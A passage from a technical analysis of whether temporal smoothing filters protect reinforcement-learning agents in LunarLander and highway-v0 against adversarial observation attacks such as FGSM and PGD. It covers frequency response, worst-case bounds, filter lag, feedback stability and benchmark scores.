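For a gradient attack, one can also calculate how much of the effect on the current decision remains after averaging. Suppose the policy's score is roughly linear over the window and the attacker uses FGSM. An older perturbation strengthens the current attack on inputs where its sign matches the current perturbation's and weakens it on the others. If the matching inputs account for 80 per cent of the current gradient's total absolute size, the older perturbation has 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the current one's effect. With two such older perturbations in a window of three, the average keeps (1 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3, or 73 per cent, of the attack's effect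 on the score. Researchers could report this agreement between successive gradients in benchmarks to predict how much smoothing will help.

### Slow and fast oscillations

Any sequence of perturbations is a sum of oscillations at different speeds, and a linear filter scales each oscillation separately. An oscillation that repeats every P steps has angular frequency ω = 2π/P. Averaging it over w steps multiplies it by

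(1/w) · (1 + e^(−iω) + e^(−2iω) + …), with w terms in the sum

This is a geometric series, and its absolute value is the filter's *frequency response*:

G(ω) = |sin(wω/2) / (w · sin(ω/2))|

G is the share of the oscillation's amplitude that remains after averaging. The formula would divide by zero at ω = 0, but summing the series directly gives G = 1. The table includes an exponential average with α = 0.5, which has the same delay as the three-step average and reduces independent noise by the same factor of √3.

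| Steps per cycle | Moving average, w = 3 | Moving average, w = 5 | Exponential average, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

A slow oscillation barely changes within one window, so averaging removes little of it. The filter removes an oscillation completely when a whole number of cycles fits into the window, because the highs and lows then add up to zero. The response rises again once the frequency exceeds one cycle per window, so a three-step average removes a three-step oscillation but lets through a third of a two-step one. *The Running-Sum Lowpass Filter* argues against calling this filter "lowpass" because its response is not flat even at low frequencies, and only a constant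 passes at full strength. *The Scientist and Engineer's Guide to Digital Signal Processing* rates the moving average as excellent at smoothing random noise but exceptionally bad at separating one band of frequencies from another.

Filtering twice squares every entry in the table. The alternating perturbation then falls to ε/9, but a 20-step oscillation keeps 94 per cent of its amplitude and a constant perturbation keeps all of it. The delay also doubles.

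These figures are for smooth waves, and an attacker can do better with abrupt ones. Suppose the attacker holds the perturbation at +ε for three steps, then at −ε for three steps, and repeats. The table gives 0.67 for a smooth wave with the same six-step cycle. With the abrupt wave, the full ε reaches the policy whenever the three-step window contains three equal perturbations, which happens on two steps out of every six.

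### A limit on speed but not on size

The attacker can choose the worst sequence of perturbations, so the largest possible δ̄ₜ matters as well as the typical one. Its size follows from the triangle inequality, by which the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths:

‖δ̄ₜ‖ ≤ (1/w) · (‖δₜ‖ + ‖δₜ₋₁‖ + …) ≤ (1/w) · wε = ε

The proof works for both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 norm. A constant perturbation of size ε reaches the bound, so the bound can't be lowered, and in the worst case smoothing doesn't reduce the size of the perturbation at all.

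Changing the weights would not help. Stanford's *The ℓ∞ induced norm* (2008) proves that the largest factor by which a linear filter can magnify the peak of its input is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. A filter that leaves a steady reading unchanged has weights that add up to 1, so their absolute values add up to at least 1. In the worst case, every such filter therefore lets a perturbation of size ε through at full size or larger. The moving and exponential averages have no negative weights, so they never enlarge it. A filter designed to cancel its own delay can do much worse. For example, 2õₜ − õₜ₋₁ extrapolates one step ahead from the last two readings and turns an alternating perturbation of size ε into one of size 3ε.

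What averaging does restrict is the change from one step to the next. When the window moves forward, the newest perturbation enters and the oldest one leaves, while the others stay. Hence

δ̄ₜ − δ̄ₜ₋₁ = (newest perturbation − perturbation from w steps ago) / w

When a filter averages the last w observations, the perturbation in the average changes at each step by the difference between the newest perturbation and the one that leaves the window, divided by w. Each of these two perturbations has size at most ε, so the change is at most 2ε/w. Without a filter, the attacker could change the perturbation by 2ε in one step. For ε = 0.05 and w = 3, averaging lowers the limit from 0.10 to 0.033.

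For the exponential average, let mₜ be the part of the running value that comes from perturbations. Then

mₜ − mₜ₋₁ = α · (δₜ − mₜ₋₁)

Both δₜ and mₜ₋₁ have size at most ε, so the change is at most 2αε. With α = 0.5 the limit is ε, or 0.05 in the example. The three-step moving average has the same delay and the same effect on independent noise, but its limit is a third lower.

Smoothing limits how fast a perturbation can change, but not how large it can become. If the agent averages the last w observations, an attacker who wants full strength at a critical moment has to start w − 1 steps early and keep perturbing in the same direction. With w = 3, that means two extra steps, which is few in an episode of several hundred. The attacker can no longer apply a full-strength perturbation in a new direction at every step, and how much that matters depends on how long the same perturbation stays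 harmful.

*Median Temporal Ensembling* provides some evidence that a sustained push can do more damage than a series of larger but uncoordinated ones. In one of its experiments, an idealised attacker could shift a robot's combined action only within the range of the uncorrupted predictions. In one setting of a task of fitting a nut onto a peg, the robot succeeded in 83.5 per cent of episodes when the attacker made the largest possible shift at each step separately. Success fell to 65 per cent when the attacker pushed consistently in one direction under the same limit. The consistent push did more damage in all four settings tested, though the difference was statistically clear in only two. The attacker shifted actions, not observations, so the result applies to smoothed observations only by analogy. Researchers have also built observation attacks around slow or fixed perturbations.

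### The median removes short outliers

Unlike an average, a median over a window of 2K + 1 readings deletes any disturbance that lasts at most K steps and preserves any value held for K + 1 steps or more, provided the signal is otherwise steady (Pearson, Neuvo and colleagues, 2016, *Generalized Hampel Filters*). Pearson and colleagues centre the window on the reading to be filtered, so it includes later readings. An agent does not yet have those, so its median produces the same values K steps late.

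The next table compares the settings of Mohan and colleagues (a three-step mean and a five-step median) with a five-step mean. For each, it gives the largest shift at the policy's input once the window is full, if the true reading stays constant.

| Perturbation | Mean, w = 3 | Mean, w = 5 | Median, w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε for one step | ε/3 | ε/5 | 0 |
| ε for two steps in a row | 2ε/3 | 2ε/5 | 0 |
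| ε for three steps in a row | ε | 3ε/5 | ε |
| Alternating ±ε | ε/3 | ε/5 | ε |
| Constant ε | ε | ε | ε |
| Gaussian noise (standard deviation) | 0.58σ | 0.45σ | 0.54σ |

The median does not remove a perturbation that alternates between +ε and −ε. Any five successive readings contain three of one sign and two of the other, so their median is always +ε or −ε. Lee and Kang (1996) note in *Theoretical analysis of the properties of the pseudomedian filter* that even a short stretch of such a rapidly fluctuating two-valued signal passes through a median filter without losing amplitude, except at its ends.

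The same reasoning applies to FGSM under an ℓ∞ budget, whatever the order of the signs. The attack shifts every number up or down by exactly ε, unless its gradient is zero. While the true reading is constant, each of the five readings in the window is either ε above or ε below it, and so is their median. The filter may delay the perturbation or change its sign, but it cannot make it smaller. The median also doesn't limit the rate of change, since its output jumps by 2ε in one step when the majority in the window switches from −ε to +ε.

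The median can fail to remove even an isolated perturbation when the signal is moving. Gallagher and Wise (1981), in *A theoretical analysis of the properties of median filters*, proved that a signal passes through the filter unchanged if it is locally monotone, meaning that it only rises or only falls over short stretches. If a lander descends by 0.02 per step and ε is at most 0.01, no perturbation can make one height reading higher than the one before it. The five readings in the window are then already in order, so the median is the middle one, which is two steps old and still contains its perturbation. For this lander, the median would therefore only add delay at the two smallest non-zero budgets in the benchmark, 0.005 and 0.01.

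In the worst case, the median does no better than the mean. Under an ℓ∞ budget, every reading lies within ε of its true value, so the median of the readings lies within ε of the median of the true values. Under an ℓ2 budget, the per-feature median can even increase the perturbation. Suppose there are three features, a window of three and a constant true observation. The attacker shifts features 1 and 2 by ε/√2 at one step, features 2 and 3 at the next, and features 1 and 3 after that. Each perturbation has length ε, but each feature is wrong in two of the three readings, so all three medians shift by ε/√2, a combined shift of length 1.22ε. With a window of five, the attacker can reach 1.29ε, whereas the shift in a moving average never exceeds ε. This matters for the SAC agents in the benchmark, because the attacks on them have ℓ2 budgets.

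The median works best against rare, large errors, because its output stays within the range of the correct readings as long as these are in the majority. *Median Temporal Ensembling* tested this on the overlapping action predictions of a robot policy. In 53,704 time steps at which fewer than half of the predictions were corrupted, the median never left the range of the clean ones, while the mean left it 81 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the setting. When exactly half were corrupted, the median left the range 71 to 84 per cent of the time. The paper also proves that a shift common to all the predictions moves both the mean and the median by the same amount.

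A small perturbation budget removes much of the median's advantage over the mean. A faulty sensor can produce an error of any size, but an attacker limited to ε can move a three-step mean by at most ε/3 with one perturbed reading. Pearson and colleagues likewise describe median filters as much better suited to spikes than to low-level noise. Nor does the median in general preserve sudden jumps, such as a lander's leg touching the ground, better than linear filtering does, although this is a common argument for using it. *Does median filtering truly preserve edges better than linear filtering?* (2009) shows that the two kinds of filter have similar worst-case errors at ordinary noise levels, and that the median does clearly better only when the noise is very low.

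Mohan and colleagues found that the mean outperformed the median in most settings, and concluded that the perturbations in their benchmark were "correlated across time" and not isolated outliers. Isolated outliers were unlikely anyway, because the attacks perturb every observation. But the mean's better performance is weak evidence of correlation. Neither filter reduces a perfectly correlated perturbation, and the mean has its greatest advantage when the signs alternate, which is a strong negative correlation between neighbouring steps. The two windows also differ in length, so the median delays a steadily changing observation by two steps and the mean by one. Measuring the correlation would require recording the perturbations and calculating ρ₁ and ρ₂.

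## What smoothing costs in delay and distorted observations

Smoothing delays the policy's input at every step, even without an attack. The resulting loss in performance depends on how fast the observation changes and how strongly the policy reacts to it.

### The lag and the break-even point

Suppose a reading changes by v at every step, so that its value k steps ago was oₜ − kv. The average of the last w readings is then

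oₜ − (v/w) · (0 + 1 + … + (w − 1)) = oₜ − v(w − 1)/2

because the numbers from 0 to w − 1 add up to w(w − 1)/2. This is the value the reading had (w − 1)/2 steps earlier. The *lag* is thus one step for w = 3 and two steps for w = 5, and it causes an error of v(w − 1)/2. An exponential average, once it has settled, lags by (1 − α)/α steps, which is also one step for α = 0.5.

In exchange for this error, the filter reduces noise. If every reading contains independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the mean squared error without a filter is σ². With the filter, the noise contributes σ²/w and the lag contributes v²(w − 1)²/4. Smoothing lowers the error only if

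σ²/w + v²(w − 1)²/4 < σ²

Subtracting σ²/w from both sides and dividing by (w − 1)/w gives v²w(w − 1)/4 < σ², or

σ > v · √(w(w − 1))/2

Suppose an observation changes by v at each step and carries independent, zero-mean noise with standard deviation σ. Averaging the latest w observations reduces the mean squared error only if σ exceeds 1.22v for a window of three, or 2.24v for a window of five. The window with the smallest error satisfies w²(w − 1) = 2σ²/v². This gives a window of three when σ = 3v, which cuts the mean squared error from 9v² to 4v², and a window of five only when σ is about 7v.

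These figures overstate the filter's benefit, because an attacker's perturbations are rarely independent. With the correlations of 0.8 and 0.64 from the earlier example, a three-step average keeps 83 per cent of the variance, and the break-even point rises from 1.22v to 2.4v. A constant perturbation has no break-even point, because the filter leaves it unchanged and only adds lag.

### A fiftieth of a second in LunarLander

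The LunarLander-v2 source code, *lunar_lander.py*, advances the simulation by 0.02 seconds per step. A three-step average therefore delays the readings by one step, or 0.02 seconds, and a five-step median delays them by two steps, or 0.04 seconds.

The error this delay causes depends on the scale of each reading. According to Gymnasium, an observed height of 1 stands for 6.67 units of distance, and an observed vertical velocity of 1 stands for 7.5 units per second. In one step, the observed height therefore changes by 7.5/(50 · 6.67) = 0.0225 times the observed vertical velocity. The corresponding factor is 0.01 for the horizontal position and 0.05 for the tilt angle. In free fall, gravity changes the observed vertical velocity by 0.027 per step.

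| Reading | Change per step | Lag error, w = 3 | Lag error, w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position, moving sideways at 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Tilt, turning at 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Height, descending at 0.5 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| Vertical velocity, free fall | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.053 |

Most of these errors are well below 0.05, the largest budget in the benchmark of Mohan and colleagues. The exception is the vertical velocity in free fall, where a window of five produces an error slightly larger than that budget. Even a window of three has a break-even point of 0.033 for this reading, so if the perturbations were independent with σ = ε, averaging would improve the reading at only one of the four non-zero budgets.

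Errors of the same size can do different amounts of harm, though. Smoothing makes all the readings lag together, so the averaged observation is close to one the craft produced a step earlier, and the policy responds roughly as it should have then. The simplified lander from earlier fires its engine when its score, −2h − 3v, is positive, where v is the vertical velocity. With LunarLander's scaling, the score rises by about 0.09 per step in free fall at a velocity of −0.30, so a one-step lag makes the engine fire one step late. FGSM with ε = 0.05 lowers the score by 0.25, which delays the engine by nearly three steps.

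The delays from smoothing and from the attack can add up. During a descent, both make the craft appear higher and slower than it is. If the attacker shifts the observations in the same direction for the whole window, the filter removes none of the perturbation and the engine fires nearly four steps late.

Averaging distorts the leg contacts differently. Each contact is 0 or 1, so when a leg touches down, a three-step average gives 1/3, then 2/3, then 1. The error on the first step is 0.67, more than 13 times the largest budget. Unfiltered observations contain only 0 or 1 for each contact, so the network's output for fractional values is an incidental result of its training. The damage may be slight because these values last only 0.04 seconds per touchdown, but a bouncing leg produces them repeatedly while the craft is close to the ground. A median with an odd window always outputs 0 or 1,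 although with w = 5 it registers the contact two steps late.

### A full second on the highway

The benchmark's other environment is highway-v0, in which a car drives among traffic and earns reward for speed, keeping to the right and avoiding collisions. In the default configuration, listed in Farama Foundation's *Highway*, the simulation runs at 15 frames per second, but the policy chooses an action only once a second, and an episode lasts 40 seconds. The three-step average, which delayed observations by 0.02 seconds in LunarLander, therefore delays them by one second here, and the five-step median delays them by two.

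The observation is a five-by-five array of numbers. According to the Farama Foundation's *Observations*, the first row describes the agent's own car, and each of the others describes a nearby vehicle relative to it. The columns are a presence flag, position along and across the road, and velocity in each of those directions. The Farama Foundation's observation code scales positions and velocities using the maximum speed, which the Farama Foundation's *Kinematics* gives as 40 metres per second, and the lane width, which *Source code for highway_env.road.lane* sets at 4 metres. On a four-lane road, a change of 1 in the observation represents 200 metres along the road, 16 metres across it, or 80 metres per second. An attacker with ε = 0.05 can therefore shift another vehicle's observed position by up to 10 metres along the road and 0.8 metres across it.

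If the agent's car closes on a slower one at 5 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 0.025 per step. A three-step average then overstates the gap by 5 metres, or one car length. A five-step median overstates it by 10 metres, equal to the largest perturbation budget. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, both errors double.

Lane changes cause larger errors. Moving over by one lane changes the sideways position by 0.25, five times the largest budget. According to the Farama Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a lane change typically takes 15 simulation frames, or one decision. At the next decision, a three-step average places the car a third of the way across, an error of 2.7 metres, and one decision later it is still 1.3 metres off. The five-step median shows the car in its old lane for two decisions, then in the new one. A policy that has just changed lanes could therefore act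 as though it hadn't and repeat the manoeuvre.

These timings may not apply to the benchmark's SAC agent. The default settings normalise the reward to at most 1 per step, so a 40-step episode cannot return more than 40. Mohan and colleagues report a best training reward of 163.5 for SAC, so its step length, episode length or reward must have differed from the defaults. They do not specify which, so the agent's lag in seconds is unknown.

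### Averaging two vehicles into one

A moving average assumes that each entry in the observation describes the same thing at every step, which is often false in highway-v0. Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.road.road* shows that the simulator sorts the other vehicles by their distance along the road, whether ahead or behind. With the default observation settings, it also drops any vehicle more than two car lengths, or 10 metres, behind the agent. When an overtaken car drops off the list, every vehicle below it moves up a row.

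In the following example, the agent's car gains 5 metres per step on car A, in the neighbouring lane, and car B, further ahead in the agent's lane. The table shows the second row of the observation at each step, converted to metres.

| Step | Vehicle in the row | Distance ahead | Sideways offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −3 | 4 |
| 2 | A | −8 | 4 |
| 3 | B | 25 | 0 |
| Three-step average | – | 4.7 | 2.7 |

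At step 3, car A is 13 metres behind and drops out of the list, so car B moves into its row. Averaging A's old readings with B's produces a car that does not exist, less than one car length ahead and straddling two lanes. The true distance to B is 25 metres, so the error is 20 metres, or 0.10 in the observation. A policy receiving this row might well brake or swerve on an open road. The same happens in the rows below, where B's old readings mix with those of whichever car takes its place.

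Two cars ahead can also swap rows when one passes the other. The distance entry barely changes, because the cars are then almost equally far away, but their lanes and speeds may differ a lot. The simulator fills empty rows with zeros, so if a vehicle appears 180 metres ahead in a row that was empty, the average gives it a presence of 1/3 and a distance of 60 metres. A per-feature median avoids fractional presences, but it can combine the distance of one car with the speed of another.

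Even without a filter, ordinary networks learn mediocre policies from this observation. The Farama Foundation's maintainers suggest reordering as a reason, since a familiar scene in a new order looks like a new state. They recommend networks whose output does not depend on row order. Such a network would not solve the filtering problem, because the averaging happens before the observation reaches it. The filter would need to track each vehicle as it moves between rows and average its readings separately. But the observation contains no vehicle identities, so the filter would have to infer them from readings that the attacker has altered.

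### When delay makes a feedback loop unstable

So far the lag has been an error in a single observation. It also affects what happens over many steps, since the agent's actions determine its later observations. Let x be the distance from a target, and suppose that at each step the agent corrects a fixed multiple k of the average distance:

x(t + 1) = x(t) − k · (average of the last w values of x)

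The constant k is the *gain*. Without a filter (w = 1), a gain of 1 reaches the target in one step, a gain between 1 and 2 overshoots but still converges, and a gain above 2 makes every overshoot larger than the last.

To find the limit for a longer window, look for an oscillation that neither grows nor shrinks. It has the form x(t) = zᵗ with z = e^(iθ), where θ is the angle it advances per step. Substituting this into the equation gives

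z − 1 + (k/w) · (1 + z⁻¹ + … + z^(−(w−1))) = 0

The bracket is a geometric series with the sum (1 − z^(−w))/(1 − z⁻¹). Solving for k gives

k = w · (1 − z)(1 − z⁻¹)/(1 − z^(−w)) = 4w · sin²(θ/2)/(1 − e^(−iwθ))

The gain is a real number, so the denominator must be real too. It is real and non-zero only when e^(−iwθ) = −1, which makes it 2. The smallest angle that satisfies this condition is θ = π/w, and it gives the largest stable gain:

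k_max = 2w · sin²(π/(2w))

The loop is stable for positive gains k below a limit that depends on the window length w. The limit is 2 for both w = 1 (no filter) and w = 2, 1.5 for w = 3, about 0.95 for w = 5 and about 0.49 for w = 10. At the limit, the loop oscillates with a period of 2w steps.

A gain of 1, which is ideal without a filter, is therefore stable with a window of three but unstable with a window of five. The next table shows x for k = 1, starting after x has been 1 for long enough to fill the window.

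| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w = 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.78 | −0.30 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.37 | −0.03 |
| w = 5 | 1 | 0 | −0.80 | −1.24 | −1.23 | −0.78 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 1.31 |

In all three cases the agent reaches the target after one step. With a filter, it then moves past the target and swings back and forth, because the average still includes old distances. The swings die out with w = 3, but with w = 5 each swing is about 5 per cent larger than the last. There is no attack in this example, and the agent's policy is optimal for the unfiltered task.

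The gain is a correction per step, so it depends on how often the agent acts. A controller that removes an error with a time constant of half a second has a gain of about 0.04 at LunarLander's 50 steps per second, far below any of these limits. In highway-v0, where a single decision can complete a lane change, the gain is close to 1. This rough comparison suggests that the same smoothing window is much riskier in highway-v0 than in LunarLander.

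A moving average still destabilises control less than a pure delay of the same lag, in which the policy receives only the reading from d steps ago. By the same method, the largest stable gain under a pure delay is 2 · sin(π/(4d + 2)), which is 1 for one step and 0.62 for two. Moving averages with those lags allow gains of 1.5 and 0.95 because they include the newest reading. Experiments with delayed observations therefore probably overstate the harm that a moving average of the same lag would do.

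### Running a policy with a filter it was not trained with

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) studied almost the same loop in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*. In their simplest task, each action moves the agent directly, so the ideal action equals the distance to the goal, a gain of 1. The trained networks instead learned something close to an all-or-nothing response. They pushed the agent hard in one direction or the other even when the goal was near, so it oscillated around the goal.

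Mysore and colleagues tested whether filtering a well-trained network's actions could stop them from oscillating, using filters they had tuned to work smoothly with a classical controller. A median filter and an exponential average caused minor overshoot and oscillation. A *finite impulse response* filter, a weighted sum of a fixed number of recent values, caused a complete loss of control. A moving average is one such filter, but others can have very different weights and much longer delays.

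These filters acted on actions, whereas temporal smoothing acts on observations. For a linear policy the two are equivalent, since the average of the actions is the action for the average observation. For a neural network they differ, but both add a delay to the control loop that was absent in training. Mysore and colleagues suggest that the network overfits the original dynamics and overcompensates when the system responds differently. A simpler explanation may also apply. An all-or-nothing policy has a very high gain near the target, so the stability limit leaves no margin for extra delay.

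The obvious remedy is to train the policy with the filter in place, but reinforcement learning algorithms usually assume that the current observation contains everything needed to predict what comes next (the *Markov property*), and an average does not. Heights of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.46 have the same average as 0.46, 0.48 and 0.50, though the craft is falling in the first case and rising in the second. In LunarLander the velocity readings would help to tell these cases apart, but the filter averages those as well. In preliminary tests by Mysore and colleagues, adding a filter during training without also giving the network a history of states could make learning fail completely. With the history, they had some success on simple tasks but none on a quadrotor drone.

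Giving the network a history of raw observations can defeat the defence. If it receives the three-step average together with the two previous raw observations, it can recover the newest one by multiplying the average by three and subtracting the other two. Training on clean observations encourages this, because the newest observation is the most useful. The network would learn to undo the filter, and the perturbation would then affect it at full strength. A designer would have to supply past actions instead of raw observations, or include perturbations in the training so that the network performs better by using the average.

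Mysore and colleagues chose to drop the filter and change the training objective. Their method, *Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness* (CAPS), subtracts two penalties from the objective J that the policy maximises:

J_CAPS = J − λ_T · ‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖ − λ_S · ‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄ₜ)‖

The first penalty discourages large changes of action between successive states. The second discourages differences between the action for a state and the action for s̄ₜ, a randomly shifted copy of that state, so it resembles the penalty of Zhang and colleagues. The constants λ_T and λ_S weight the two penalties. In the simple task, CAPS brought the response close to the ideal straight line. On the drone, it cut power consumption by almost 80 per cent compared with an earlier learned controller, but tracked somewhat less accurately.

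CAPS had a mixed effect on reward in LunarLander. Across 11 agents per setting, SAC's mean reward in the continuous version was 282 with CAPS and 278 without, a difference well within the variation between agents. PPO's mean reward fell from 169 to 141 with CAPS, also with wide variation. CAPS does not delay the observation. It lowers the policy's gain, so an agent trained with it should tolerate a filter better than one trained without it, but the paper does not test CAPS with a filter.

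### How much delay trained policies tolerate

The clearest evidence on delays of the length smoothing introduces comes from *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024). They trained PPO agents to swing a pendulum up and balance it, then delayed the observations by two samples (0.1 seconds), the same lag as a five-step average. An ordinary network could no longer hold the pendulum upright, but a network with a limit on its *Lipschitz constant* still could. This constant is the largest ratio between a change in output and the change in input that causes it. Without the delay, the two networks scored almost the same, −153 for the ordinary network and −157 for the limited one.

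Their explanation is consistent with the feedback loop. The best unconstrained policy reverses the motor at a sharp boundary, so a slightly stale observation near that boundary produces the opposite action. The limit smooths the boundary and lowers the gain. Tightening the limit improved both tolerance of delay and resistance to attacks, up to a point. The tightest setting harmed performance because swinging up a pendulum requires fairly abrupt actions.

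Experiments with longer delays mostly show severe losses. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) calls the results of ignoring a five-step delay in a physical task catastrophic, although that delay was in carrying out actions, not in observing. In *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025), SAC with no adjustment for random delays of up to 5, 10 or 20 steps did about as well as a random policy on simulated robots. Even the shortest of these maximum delays is more than twice the lag of the benchmark's filters. The results show that delay can ruin a policy, but they are weak evidence about the effect of a lag of one or two steps.

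*World models*, learned simulators of the environment, can compensate for much of a short delay, but a smoothed policy has no world model to correct its lag. *Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Observations via World Models* (2024) tested an agent trained without delay, using its world model to predict the current state from the delayed observation and the actions taken since. The agent performed very well at short delays, but as the delay grew, its performance fell faster than that of agents trained for the delay.

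No delay is short enough to be safe in every task. The same paper constructs an example with three states, in which the agent earns 1 point per step for taking the right action in the first state. With probability δ, chance moves it to the second state, where a different action brings it back. The wrong action sends it to a third state, from which there is no return. An agent with current observations always avoids the trap. With a delay of one step it cannot tell which state it is in, and the best value it can achieve is the following fraction of the undelayed value:

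(1 − γ)/((1 − γδ)(1 − γ(1 − δ)))

When δ = 0, nothing is random and the fraction is 1, so the delay causes no loss. With γ = 0.99, the fraction falls to 10 per cent for δ = 0.1 and to 4 per cent for δ = 0.5. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) proves that for any number of steps d, there is a task in which a delay of d does no harm but a delay of d + 1 causes a lasting loss. Designers therefore can't assume that a window one step longer will do only slightly more harm.

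Randomness also matters in experiments, as it did in that example. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) trained agents separately for a range of constant delays. In a deterministic simulation, performance dropped at first and then changed little as the delay grew. With random noise added to the actions, performance kept declining. An agent that knows its past actions can work out its current state if the environment is predictable, but noise prevents this. An observation attack also makes the agent's actions less predictable, so a filter's lag may reduce performance more under attack than it does in tests on clean observations.

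## Measured results across two environments and three algorithms

In RoAd-RL, the June 2026 benchmark, a three-step moving average raised the scores of attacked agents in 6 of 18 cases, made no difference in 3 and lowered them in 9. The only large gain was on the landing task, and the largest drops were on the highway task, where averaging almost halved the return of an agent that the attacks had barely affected.

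### Six agents and 192 configurations

Mohan and colleagues trained one agent for each combination of environment and algorithm, using the default settings of Stable Baselines3. The last column gives each agent's highest mean reward over a window of 200 training episodes.

| Environment | Algorithm | Training episodes | Best mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | DQN | 4,227 | 273.4 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 2,328 | 122.5 |
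| LunarLander | SAC | 3,089 | 286.0 |
| Highway | DQN | 4,087 | 19.1 |
| Highway | PPO | 2,898 | 28.1 |
| Highway | SAC | 2,376 | 163.5 |

The study tested each of the six combinations of environment and algorithm without an attack and under FGSM, PGD and JSMA. It ran each of these four conditions with no defence and with each of seven defences, which makes 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 configurations. Each configuration used attack budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05, with three random seeds per budget and 40 episodes per seed, for a total of 600 episodes per configuration and 115,200 overall.

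The three seeds vary the starting situations, not the training. Each episode's seed is the experiment seed times 10,007, plus the episode's number. If the numbering restarts at each budget, all configurations in an environment share the same 120 starting situations, which would make the comparison between defences fairer. A second agent trained in the same way might still respond differently to the same filter. Mysore and colleagues trained 11 agents per setting and found wide variation among them.

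The published table covers 126 of the 192 configurations. It omits all the unattacked runs and a defence that clips observations to the range from −1 to 1. The unattacked runs matter most, because they would show directly how much the moving average lowers performance without an attack.

### How normalised AUC works

Mohan and colleagues summarise the results for the five budgets in one number, the *normalised AUC*. They plot the return against ε, take the area under the curve from 0 to 0.05, and divide it by the area for the same agent with no attack and no defence. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as it normally does.

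Suppose an agent normally earns a return of 250, and an attack reduces it as shown in the following table. The trapezoid rule, the usual way to calculate the area under the curve of return against attack budget, joins neighbouring points with straight lines. It weights each return according to the gaps between the budgets.

| Budget ε | Return | Weight | Return × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 5% | 12.5 |
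| 0.005 | 245 | 10% | 24.5 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 20% | 46.0 |
| 0.025 | 190 | 40% | 76.0 |
| 0.05 | 120 | 25% | 30.0 |

The last column sums to 189, so the normalised AUC is 189/250 = 0.756. The two largest budgets account for 65 per cent of the weight, and the unattacked return for only 5 per cent.

A single score can't separate the damage done by the attack from the damage done by the defence. A filter that cut the return to 189 at every attack budget, including zero, would also score 0.756, even though the attack caused none of the loss. The score can also be negative, because a lander that crashes or wastes fuel can finish with a return below zero.

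### Scores with and without smoothing

The moving average uses w = 3 and the median w = 5. The last column shows how much the moving average changed the score compared with no defence.

| Agent | Attack | No defence | Moving average | Median | Change from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander DQN | FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.794 | +0.012 |
| | PGD | 0.848 | 0.871 | 0.847 | +0.023 |
| | JSMA | 0.920 | 0.885 | 0.886 | −0.035 |
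| LunarLander PPO | FGSM | 1.282 | 0.825 | 1.468 | −0.457 |
| | PGD | 1.428 | 1.316 | 1.426 | −0.112 |
| | JSMA | 1.471 | 1.299 | 1.474 | −0.172 |
| LunarLander SAC | FGSM | 0.967 | 0.970 | 0.968 | +0.003 |
| | PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.656 | **+0.162** |
| | JSMA | 0.802 | 0.837 | 0.819 | +0.035 |
| Highway DQN | FGSM | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.953 | −0.005 |
| | PGD | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.979 | +0.004 |
| | JSMA | 1.001 | 0.993 | 0.989 | −0.008 |
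| Highway PPO | FGSM | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| | PGD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| | JSMA | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Highway SAC | FGSM | 1.002 | 0.541 | 0.530 | **−0.461** |
| | PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.546 | **−0.474** |
| | JSMA | 1.003 | 0.547 | 0.549 | **−0.456** |

The moving average and the median each scored higher than no defence in 6 comparisons, tied in 3 and scored lower in 9. These results do not support the claim in Mohan and colleagues' abstract that temporal smoothing "consistently achieves strong performance".

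The narrower claim in the paper's discussion, that smoothing is the most reliable defence on LunarLander, is better supported. For the DQN and SAC landers, the moving average was the best of the six defences in the table in five of six cases, and trailed the median by 0.001 in the other. But the other defences were weak. For the DQN lander, the moving average's two small gains and one loss cancel out, leaving the mean over the three attacks at 0.854 with or without the filter.

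The filter raised the SAC lander's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752, which Mohan and colleagues describe as a relative recovery of about 27 per cent. This restored about 40 per cent of the score lost to the attack. PGD was the most damaging of the three attacks on this agent, so an attacker free to choose among them would do less damage to the filtered lander. The DQN lander's worst score improved only from 0.793 to 0.805.

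The table has no error bars, but converting some of the differences into landings helps show whether they could be due to chance. If the DQN lander's clean return was close to its best training reward, a gain of 0.012 is about 3 points per episode. A safe landing in place of a crash is worth at least 200 points, so two extra safe landings in 120 episodes would account for the whole gain. By the same calculation, the gain of 0.162 for SAC is about 46 points per episode, or 28 more safe landings in 120, which is hard to attribute to chance. The differences of up to 0.008 for the highway DQN are almost certainly too small to be meaningful.

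### Why averaging helped against PGD on the lander

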